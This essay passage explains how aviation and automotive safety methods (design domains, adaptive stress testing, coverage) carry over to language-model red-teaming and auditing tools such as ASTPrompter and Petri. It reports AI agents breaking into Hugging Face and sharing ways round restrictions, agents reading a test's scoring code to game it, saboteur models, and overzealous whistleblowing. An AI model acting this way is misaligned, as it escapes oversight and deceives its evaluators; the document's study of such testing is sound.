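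Khlaaf also objects when AI researchers equate safety with alignment. If alignment means that a system does what people want, then alignment is a requirement like any other, and a system that meets its requirements can still cause harm. Alignment researchers could reply that avoiding harm is part of what they want from a model. That is fair, but it does not address harms that nobody foresaw, which are the reason for doing a hazard analysis.

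Road types and weather mean little for a language model, so Khlaaf replaces them with five categories:

- Application, such as health, law, finance or transport.
- Users and agents. Besides the end user, these include the people the model makes decisions about, the workers who label its training data and anyone assigned to supervise it.
- Vector, the part of the system through which harm can arise or spread, from sensors and training data to source code and the user interface.
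- Protected characteristics, such as age, race, disability and language.
- Assets, such as data, money, computing power and staff.

The analyst picks one application and goes through all the categories, looking for hazards in their combinations. One of Khlaaf's examples is a neural network that classifies skin cancer. The training data may include too few images of darker skin, which makes the network more likely to miss a cancer on a patient who is not white. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, critical and probable, on a scale like the one used for Codex. The analyst then proposes a remedy, which becomes a safety requirement, and rates the hazard again. This process continues until no undesirable risk remains.

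These categories are better for prompting questions than for setting limits. A car can check for daylight before it starts to drive itself, but "race" and "training data" are only topics for an analyst to investigate, and someone still has to turn the findings into a limit. For the skin-cancer network, the limit might be that clinics use it only on skin types for which it has passed tests. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, since developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

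### One model as a medical assistant and a coding agent

Suppose that a hospital and a software company build products on the same model. Using Khlaaf's categories, they might write down these limits:

| Category | Medical assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Summarises records and drafts orders on one adult ward | Edits the code of one internal program |
| Users and agents | The ward's clinicians, who sign every order | The company's programmers, who approve every change |
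| Vector | The hospital's record system, with no web access | An isolated copy of the code, with no web access |
| Protected characteristics | Only the age groups and languages covered in testing | Depends on what the program does |
| Assets | Can read the ward's records but cannot alter them | Has no passwords for live systems |

A hospital that uses a general-purpose model can enforce many of its own operating limits. For example, its record system can refuse requests for the records of patients on other wards, whatever the model outputs. The model's developer can't enforce this limit because it doesn't know which ward or patient a request concerns, but it can tell the hospital which languages it tested and what kinds of error it found.

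In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many such rules ordinary program code can enforce. For an electronic medical records assistant, they had language models write the rules, partly with an automated version of STPA, and judged that code could enforce 34 of the 57 that applied. The figures were 42 of 51 for an airline's customer-service agent and 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car. Most of the enforceable rules needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

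Code cannot enforce some very important rules, including never inventing information and not offering medical judgement. A program can check whose record the assistant opened, but not whether a sentence in its summary amounts to a diagnosis. The share of rules that code can enforce is also only a rough guide for a real hospital, whose staff would write different rules.

Coding agents are harder to set limits for. Hong and colleagues class Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. They reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for AI agents and found only five with checkable rules that applied across an agent's tasks, all for agents with a narrow job. The software company can narrow its agent too, by giving it an isolated machine and few permissions. The company should enforce those limits because it owns the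 machine. The developer can supply permission settings, but a user may be able to loosen them.

Even then, the limits cover where the agent works, not where its code is used. If the internal program controls a syringe pump, an agent confined to an isolated machine can still write an error that gives a patient the wrong dose, and whoever assesses the pump would have to catch it.

An agent also needs a safe fallback, like a car pulling over, for when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the operational design domain to agents built on language models, and includes access rules and social norms as well as physical conditions. Inside the domain, the system sets how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint.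 Outside it, the system restricts the plan or calls a human. In the paper's example, a care robot has three rooms to visit. The system blocks the visit to one room because it is closed for a clinical procedure, and makes the robot go slowly because a corridor is dim.

This is a position paper, and its example is easy because a robot in a corridor can safely stand still. A coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The agent's designers would have to work out a safe stopping point for each kind of task.

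### Assessing the model instead

Frontier developers mostly test the model itself. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, as opposed to the "downstream" assessment of a product in use. Google DeepMind's framework, as they described it in January 2025, set thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological threats, carry out cyberattacks, acquire resources for itself and speed up AI research. These thresholds apply whatever product the model ends up in.

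Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, and an attacker will not keep to the intended ones. A careful assessment of a medical assistant would not reveal whether its underlying model could help someone produce a pathogen. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) strongly favours assessing safety in context, but accepts that some capabilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. It says developers should make sure that models do not show such behaviour, and then assess safety once the context is known.

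According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit also appear to concentrate on worst cases. This resembles a design basis threat, but a model that handles the worst case won't necessarily handle milder ones, as a sea wall would. A model that refuses every request about pathogens may still give a nurse the wrong dose. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that nobody explained how the companies chose these cases, and note that studies of healthcare, law and education found very different hazards. They doubt that anyone can easily list enough worst cases for AI, because things can go wrong in so many ways.

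The paper argues that the only way to find out whether the proposed assurance methods work is to take representative applications through all eight steps.

Car manufacturers may analyse a component as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues recall a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel, only the rear axle, or the rear axle and both front wheels. Covering all the possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor had layouts, too many to list.

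A set of representative applications also fails to set a boundary, because it leaves out any use nobody thought to include, and a malicious user will probably look for exactly such a use. Assessing the application is still the right approach for ordinary errors, and a developer who skips it will miss most of the harm. Testing the model makes more sense for deliberate misuse, because the developer does not get to choose the application.

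McDermid and colleagues suggest dividing the work among regulators. Maritime agencies, for example, would check AI that plans ships' voyages. National AI regulators would handle failures that spread across industries and direct uses of general-purpose models, such as influencing elections.

### Deriving the limits from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain early in development, and they can get it wrong when conditions interact, as when a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the domain from recorded data, and tests the method on synthetic problems and a real case from aviation.

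Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, such as altitude or speed. Around each point known to be inside the domain, the method places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition, the functions give values α₁, α₂ and so on, and the method combines them:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

If two known points give 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give 0, α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the domain if α reaches a threshold. Engineers set this threshold using additional known points and the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If α is too high at a point known to be outside, the method narrows the bell curve that contributes most to α and repeats until α falls below the threshold.

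This can follow the data more closely than a straight-edged shape drawn around all the points. If an aircraft has flown fast in clear air and slowly in fog, that shape would also include medium speeds in moderate fog, even if nobody has tried them.

The method needs a fixed list of continuous measurements, and similar measurements must call for similar safe responses. Altitude and airspeed meet both conditions, but language does not. A question about the dose for a 70 kg patient differs by one character from the same question about a 7 kg patient, yet the safe doses are very different. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to write rules for existing tests. In one set of tests, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about a sales lead for privacy reasons but answer another with almost identical wording.

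Christensen and colleagues avoid learned detectors because a learned detector would need its own safety assurance and its own operational design domain. Engineers could apply the method to text by using a neural network to convert the text into numbers, but that network would also need both.

### Where limits hold

An operating limit works if whoever or whatever controls the system during use can check the condition and block use when it isn't met. The car can check for daylight, and the hospital's record system can check the ward. Products with a narrow job, few tools and tight permissions are therefore good candidates for such limits. Hong and colleagues found that enforcing rules in code left their three agents completing at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked action prompted them to try a safer one. Many developers are missing this easy opportunity. Of the 25 sets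 of tests for narrow agents in the review, 20 had no checkable rules that applied across tasks.

Operating limits are much weaker when the public has open access to a model through a chat window or a programming interface. The developer can filter requests and close accounts, but it sees little beyond the text of each request. A question about drug doses may come from a student revising for an exam or from software that is about to set an infusion pump. People also use products in ways they were not designed for. A clinician could paste a child's details into an assistant meant for adult patients, and a check on the patient's recorded age would not catch it.

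Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, give up most of their remaining control. The licence may prohibit medical use, but anyone who has downloaded the model can retrain it, remove its instructions and connect it to any tool. A hospital that builds on such a model can still set and enforce limits for its own product, but those limits do not bind anyone else with a copy. The developer cannot take the copies back, so it has to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

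## Falsification, from collision avoidance to language models

Before releasing a language model, its developer can test only a few of the endlessly many things people could type into it. Engineers who build collision-avoidance systems for aircraft face much the same problem. Two aircraft can approach each other in endlessly many ways, and nearly all of them end safely, so tests picked by hand or at random would rarely find a failure.

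These engineers therefore use falsification, an automated search for inputs or events that make a system violate a stated property. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from two related tasks. Let x be a sequence of events outside the system's control, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's turns, and let p(x) be its probability.

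- Falsification looks for any x that leads to a failure.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among all those that lead to a failure.
- Failure probability estimation adds up p(x) over all of them, which gives the chance that the system fails at all.

A determined search can nearly always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any self-driving software to avoid a crash. A falsification search would count that crash as a failure and stop, but an engineer learns more from a crash that is likely to happen on a real road.

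All three tasks need a simulator, where the system can fail without hurting anyone, and a failure condition precise enough for a computer to check. The search goes much faster with a measure of how close each run came to failing, because without one a near miss looks the same as an uneventful flight. The second and third tasks also need a probability model of the outside events, which engineers call disturbances.

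### Searching for near-collisions

Large airliners must carry a system that detects nearby aircraft. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their current vertical rate. The older system, TCAS, follows rules that experts wrote by hand, and it issues more unnecessary alerts as air traffic increases. The FAA developed a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a computer-optimised table.

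In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched prototypes of ACAS X for their most likely failures. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They measured distance to failure as the gap between the aircraft at their closest point. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, and for encounters between two aircraft, their probabilities came from a statistical model of how pilots fly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that such models drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

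Lee and colleagues set the search up as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and rewards. The state here is the whole simulation, including the aircraft, the pilots and ACAS X. An adversary, which is a learning algorithm, chooses the pilots' manoeuvres step by step and tries to bring about a near-collision. Its reward R depends on the stage of the run:

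- R = R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a near-collision.
- R = −d if the run ends without one, where d is the closest the aircraft came to each other.
- R = log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of manoeuvre x in state s.

The second rule guides the search toward closer encounters by scoring a miss by 600 feet higher than a miss by 3,000. The third lowers the score for manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects how likely the whole encounter is. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a near-collision and then looks for a more likely way to cause it.

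The learning algorithm was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of what it has tried. At each branch it either tries something new or repeats the option with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

Q is the average reward the option has led to so far, N is the number of visits to the branch, and n is the number of times the search has taken that option. A rarely tried option has a small n and so gets a large bonus, which keeps the search from settling too early. The constant c sets the size of that bonus.

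ACAS X came as a compiled program. Lee and colleagues could restart it, but they could not read its internal state or directly restore an earlier one. They therefore had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, which then produced the manoeuvres. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying them, and an engineer could rerun any failure exactly.

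They ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18 of the encounters. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, they found a near-collision in 25. The aircraft began on courses likely to bring them together and the adversary controlled the pilots, so these figures are not failure rates. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near-collisions.

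Most of the failures needed several unlucky events at once. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft swapped altitudes in the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Other failures required a pilot to dive suddenly at a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these dives to be even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots would have received an earlier traffic warning that the simulator left out. ACAS X could guard against them by issuing alerts sooner, but it would then interrupt more ordinary flights.

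Researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS by running two simulators side by side and rewarding the adversary for a near-collision in one system but not the other. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. The 27,000 runs targeting ACAS X included 28 near-collisions, from 10 encounters, while those targeting TCAS included 39, from 22 encounters. The search also showed that ACAS X, the newer design, alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

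Counts from an adversarial search don't measure how much safer ACAS X is. MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated failure probabilities in separate studies to answer that question. On three sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X lowered the risk of a near-collision by 17 to 54 per cent.

Lee and colleagues belonged to the ACAS X validation team and reported their findings to the system's developers. The clearest design fault they found occurs when three aircraft meet. The systems coordinate in pairs, so each aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X then gives all three pilots the same vertical rate, and the aircraft converge without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, so its rediscovery is good evidence that the search works but weaker evidence that the developers learned something new from it.

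RTCA, the US standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. Katz and colleagues note that stress testing gives no guarantee because it does not cover every possible scenario. To support the case for ACAS X, the developers also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and then ran a nine-month evaluation with airline pilots across the United States.

### ASTPrompter

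In 2024 Kochenderfer's group at Stanford, which had helped develop adaptive stress testing, applied it to language models. Researchers had already automated red-teaming by training one model to provoke another. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that those methods often produced nonsensical prompts that nobody was likely to type, so, as with the swerving car, the search had found unlikely failures.

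In ASTPrompter, an adversary model reads an ordinary Reddit conversation and adds a passage. A second model, the defender, continues from there. The adversary earns a reward if the result is toxic and its own passage was likely. Hardy and colleagues measured likelihood by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. Each element of the aircraft search has a counterpart:

| Element | ACAS X | ASTPrompter |
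|---|---|---|
| System under test | Collision-avoidance software | GPT-2 or GPT-2 XL |
| Disturbance | A pilot's manoeuvre | The adversary's passage |
| Failure condition | Two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | A high score from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier |
| Distance to failure | The aircraft's closest approach | The same toxicity score, from 0 to 1 |
| Disturbance model | Pilots' behaviour, from radar data | The passage's perplexity to the defender |

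The reward is a weighted sum of three terms: the toxicity of the defender's reply, the toxicity of the passage and reply taken together, and the log probability of the passage divided by its length. At each turn the adversary writes two passages, and training makes it more likely to write passages like the one with the higher reward. Toxic replies were so rare at first that Hardy and colleagues also trained the adversary on some prompts already known to provoke them.

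GPT-2 dates from 2019 and simply continues text, without any training to refuse. The adversary in these results was also GPT-2, and each test ran for three turns:

| Source of the prompts | Toxic replies, GPT-2 | Log perplexity | Toxic replies, GPT-2 XL | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 33.3% | 3.1 | 43.7% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 without further training | 2.7% | 3.1 | 2.9% | 3.5 |
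| GPT-2 trained only to imitate provocative prompts | 11.4% | 4.0 | 14.9% | 4.1 |
| Human-written provocative prompts | 4.3% | 4.4 | 7.6% | 4.2 |

ASTPrompter's passages were about as likely as GPT-2's ordinary output but drew toxic replies 12 to 15 times as often. When Hardy and colleagues removed the likelihood term, the share of toxic replies from GPT-2 rose from 33 to 75 per cent, but the passages became less realistic, with log perplexity rising from 3.1 to 4.0.

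Removing the reward term for combined toxicity cut the share of toxic replies to 4.5 per cent. The adversary then rarely found a toxic reply and had little to learn from, as in a search for collisions with no measure of distance. But the term also rewards the adversary for writing toxic text itself. Passage and reply together scored as toxic in 86 per cent of cases, far more often than the reply alone, so the toxic text was often the adversary's. It is less surprising for a model to continue a toxic passage than to turn toxic after an innocent remark. Hardy and colleagues left the search for innocent prompts to future work.

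### Automated auditing in 2025 and 2026

ASTPrompter is now mainly of historical interest. Later tools search for far more than toxic sentences and test models that can use software and work through long tasks. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes, in plain language, a situation or behaviour to investigate. An auditor model creates a scenario and simulates both the users and the results of any software the model being tested tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different turn. A judge model scores the transcript. In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 of these descriptions.

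One behaviour it investigated was whistleblowing. Some models, playing an employee with wide powers, tried to report their fictional company for wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, according to Mitchell (2026), *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

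Other work has improved how the search chooses its next test. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, from the same family of algorithms used to find the ACAS X failures, and divides its effort between areas where a language model has already failed and areas the search has hardly explored. *CART* (2026) compares an adaptive search with replaying a stored set of prompts. Models from DeepSeek, Google's Gemini family and the GLM family were especially sensitive to the adaptive search, while Claude was comparatively robust. A fixed set of prompts can therefore mislead someone choosing between models, because it understates the weaknesses of some more than others.

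In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, coordinating through channels outside their intended environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident gave researchers a real failure to search for. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, reduced it to four behaviours, including asking other agents for help and sharing ways round restrictions with them. They gave an auditing agent built on Petri a general description of each behaviour, with little or no information about the incident. The agent elicited all four from GLM 5.2, a publicly available model.

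The cost varied widely. Requests for help from other agents were by far the hardest to elicit and accounted for most of the computing cost. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts needed for an 80 per cent chance of at least one success is

ln 0.2 / ln(1 − q)

An 80 per cent chance of at least one success takes 16 attempts when q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10 per cent, and 161 when q is 1 per cent. Slocum and colleagues then added a reviewer model, which read each batch of attempts and suggested new ideas for the next. This cut the computing needed for an 80 per cent chance of success on the hardest behaviour by a factor of 2.2.

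The auditing agent had a description of what to look for, which nobody had before July. Slocum and colleagues note that standard alignment tests do not measure most of these behaviours, and that AI safety researchers had not flagged them as especially worrying. More computing helps much less with a rare failure that nobody has thought to describe than with one that someone has described.

### What changed in the transfer

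Checking whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other takes simple arithmetic. Nobody has a comparable formula for toxic or deceptive text, so the search relies on a second model that can be wrong. An adversary trained to raise a classifier's score may learn to exploit mistakes by the classifier as well as by the defender. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses three judge models from different companies, which reduces the influence of any one judge's errors but does not remove errors that all three share.

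The disturbance model changed even more. In collision avoidance it was based on radar records of what pilots did, whereas ASTPrompter uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under GPT-2. In the ASTPrompter results, prompts written by people were less likely under GPT-2 than its own text. Those people were trying to provoke a chatbot, so they were not typical users, but the result still shows that a prompt's likelihood under a model is a poor estimate of how likely it is in real use. A developer could get closer to what the radar data provided by fitting a model to records of real conversations, but would have to keep updating it because people bring new tasks to each new generation of AI.

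Petri does not estimate likelihood. Its second version has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible turns, partly so that the target is less likely to recognise a test, but a plausible scenario can still be very rare. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the share of scenarios that could provoke a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary". *CART* similarly warns that the share of its tests in a category does not estimate how common the problem is in the real world.

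The flight simulator also usefully limited the search by capping each run at 50 steps and letting the adversary vary only a few quantities, such as a pilot's turn rate and vertical rate. A conversation has no such short list of variables, and an AI agent may not stay inside its simulator. ACAS X had no way to read the adversary's reward function, but when Slocum and colleagues rebuilt the July incident by hand, some agents obtained the test environment's source code, read how it scored them, and changed their behaviour to suit. The researchers had to exclude those runs when they calculated their rates.

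An auditor may also be a poor adversary. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that when existing auditor models have to play a malicious user, they either refuse or fail to get the target to do harmful work. The target then looks safer than it is.

Repair is also difficult, because training a model not to repeat the failures found may leave others untouched. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. AI agents devised training methods against ten known kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained against, to Petri audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Repairs can evidently extend to unseen cases of the same kind. The results are less reassuring about kinds of failure that nobody has named, which before July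 included agents asking one another for help.

Anthropic replies to such doubts that each case of worrying behaviour is informative whatever the overall scores mean. That seems right. A single counterexample disproves the claim that a model never does something, and the developer can study it and try to fix the cause. The ACAS X team used its search results in this way and looked elsewhere for evidence that the system was safe enough.

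A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since the model may be safe or the search may be weak. Researchers can test the search by planting a fault and seeing whether the auditors find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result provides little evidence about whether the same audit would catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

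## Test coverage, from flight software to neural networks

When a search stops finding failures, engineers still have to judge whether they searched enough places. For flight software, they rely partly on coverage, the share of a program, or of the situations it could face, that a set of tests has exercised. Researchers adapted the idea to neural networks in 2017 and have since proposed versions for language models. The hard part is usually determining the denominator, the full set of things the tests ought to reach.

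### Four tests instead of eight

Developers of airborne software follow the DO-178C standard to get the FAA's approval. It grades software by how bad a failure would be and requires more thorough testing for the higher grades. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision (a true-or-false expression in the code) come out both true and false. Level A, the most critical, adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must then show that each condition (a separate true-or-false part of a decision) can change the decision's outcome on its own.

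Suppose an aircraft should sound a warning if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, or if the crew presses a test button. In code, this is (A and B) or C. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: gear up | B: aircraft low | C: button pressed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
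| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

MC/DC generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while trying every combination requires 2ⁿ. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which covers the previous edition of the standard, reports that avionics code has contained decisions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

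The smaller set can miss mistakes. If a programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote A and (B or C), the test button would work only with the gear up, and a crew checking it on the ground would hear nothing. All four tests in the table would still pass. A different fourth test, with the gear down, the aircraft low and the button pressed, would expose the mistake, and the set would still satisfy MC/DC.

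### What unexercised code reveals

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, they look for the reason. The tests may have skipped part of a requirement, or someone may have left a requirement out of the document. The code may also do something that no requirement calls for, which is a safety concern because no one has considered what happens when it runs.

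Whatever the reason for the gap, engineers may not close it by writing a test to fit the code. Any extra test has to come from a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that a tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct. Someone working from the misbracketed warning, for example, might conclude that the button is meant to stay silent when the gear is down. Hayhurst and colleagues even discourage the phrase "MC/DC testing", since coverage measures tests and is not a way of producing them.

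Bloomfield and Rushby use MC/DC to distinguish a measured claim, that engineers carried out this testing and found no errors, from a useful one, that the program contains no unreachable code. Inferring the second from the first requires a theory, meaning an accepted explanation of why the measurement supports the conclusion. For MC/DC, the explanation is roughly that if tests drawn from the requirements have exercised all the code, and the code behaved correctly each time, the program is unlikely to contain a function that no requirement mentions.

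The theory does not extend to whether the requirements are right, so full coverage would not have exposed the flaw in MCAS.

### Counting neurons

Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network executes much the same lines whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, tried ten random inputs on each of 15 networks, and the inputs ran every line of code in all of them. They proposed counting neurons, the network's individual computing units, instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

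coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

By this measure, the same ten inputs covered at most 34 per cent of any network, and less than 2 per cent of each of the three networks that classify everyday photographs.

DeepXplore also generates tests. It takes several networks trained separately for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. This saves people from having to label the right answer. The program starts with an input on which the networks agree and changes it in small steps to increase

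D + λN

D measures how far one network's answer departs from the others', N is the output of neurons that no test has yet activated, and λ sets the weight given to coverage. The program limits its changes to keep the inputs realistic. For example, it may darken a photograph or add small black patches that resemble dirt on a lens.

DeepXplore found thousands of errors across the 15 neural networks, averaging about one a second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend, but when the image was slightly darker it turned right, into the guardrail. DeepXplore's tests covered on average 34.4 per cent more neurons than randomly chosen tests. Retraining the networks on DeepXplore's tests raised accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

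These results show that DeepXplore finds errors, but not that coverage is the reason. Pei and colleagues ran three comparisons with and without the coverage term. With it, coverage rose by just over one percentage point and the program found fewer disagreements, 776 instead of 871 in the first comparison. They argue that many disagreements share a cause, and that the coverage term made the tests more diverse. But they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the original image, and two images that look very different can still cause errors for the same reason.

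### What the critics measured

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies credited coverage with finding errors that were probably found by deliberately searching for them. This explanation fits the DeepXplore comparison well.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues asked whether networks with higher coverage were more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to the input. They trained 25 networks, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it on the results of each attack, giving them 100 networks to compare. They found little correlation between coverage and robustness, and improving a network's coverage did not help make it more robust.

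The most damaging study tested coverage as a goal. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified two standard attack methods so that they also activated more neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks and checked how coverage related to three qualities of a good test set:

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
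|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Uses natural-looking inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Draws a balanced range of answers from the network | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage tended to make the tests worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective when generating tests, though they do not call the measure useless. Aviation already had a similar rule in DO-178B, which does not accept tests written from the code as evidence of coverage. DeepXplore does much the same as writing tests from the code, because it derives its tests from the network's internals to raise coverage.

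Harel-Canada and colleagues also cite earlier research that found code coverage poorly predicts how many defects a test set finds in ordinary software. Much of MC/DC's value therefore comes from the requirements the tests are based on.

### A neuron is not a requirement

A programmer adds a condition to flight software for a reason, which an engineer can usually trace to a requirement, so exercising the condition tests something specific. A neuron has no such requirement behind it, because no one assigned its function. Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron tends to detect its own feature, such as a nose or a wheel. Their evidence was that two images of the same handwritten digit activated about 74 neurons in common, while images of different digits shared about 46. This shows that the neurons carry information about the digit, but not that each one represents a separate rule that a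 test could check.

*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) borrows more literally from aviation. It proposes four criteria, modelled on MC/DC, that treat neurons in one layer as the conditions for neurons in the next. It has the same problem, because it copies the structure of MC/DC without the requirements that gave the structure its meaning.

The threshold is also arbitrary. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same network and input give 67 per cent coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75. A condition in flight software needs no threshold because it is either true or false, whereas a neuron's output varies continuously.

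A later measure called Neural Coverage, or NLC, avoids thresholds by calculating how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered it by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't show what percentage of the testing is done.

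Even a perfect count of activated neurons would not show how many of the situations that matter for safety had been tested. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the tests share the biases of the training data. If a pedestrian detector never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs, a test set could activate all its neurons without including anyone in a wheelchair.

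### Scenarios on the road

Developers of automated cars can measure coverage as the share of situations in the car's operational design domain that they have tested. They list the kinds of situation and count how many they have covered. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting, six road types and ten manoeuvres by other drivers make 1,200 combinations. If that is too many, the engineers can aim to test every pair of values at least once, which takes at least 60 tests. A car that may drive only in daylight and dry weather has far fewer combinations to cover.

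Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that engineers should define coverage by a system's specifications and hazards, because neural coverage is weak evidence about the safety of a whole system. They describe two tools that build driving scenarios. TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a structured format, checks the result, and turns it into simulator tests. SAFE does something similar with crash reports, including sketches of the road. Engineers can then measure coverage as the share of traffic rules or past accidents that their tests include.

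Both denominators have a meaning that a neuron count lacks. If no test covers a rule about giving way to ambulances, an engineer knows what is missing and why it matters. But a list of past crashes leaves out accidents that only automated cars would have, and traffic laws were written for human drivers. Each scenario also covers a continuous range of speeds and distances, so a car that brakes in time at 30 metres may not at 28. Zheng and colleagues want more tests near such boundaries. Their paper is mostly a research agenda, and they do not measure whether testing this way prevents more accidents.

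### Taxonomies, benchmarks and language models

A developer of a frontier model has no equivalent of a road from which to define everything that tests should cover. The nearest substitute is a risk taxonomy, a list of categories of harm such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. A developer that tests every category can report complete coverage of the list, but people chose those categories and may have left some out. Before July 2026, a typical taxonomy would not have included AI agents asking one another for help in getting round restrictions, so a test set could have covered every category without testing for that behaviour.

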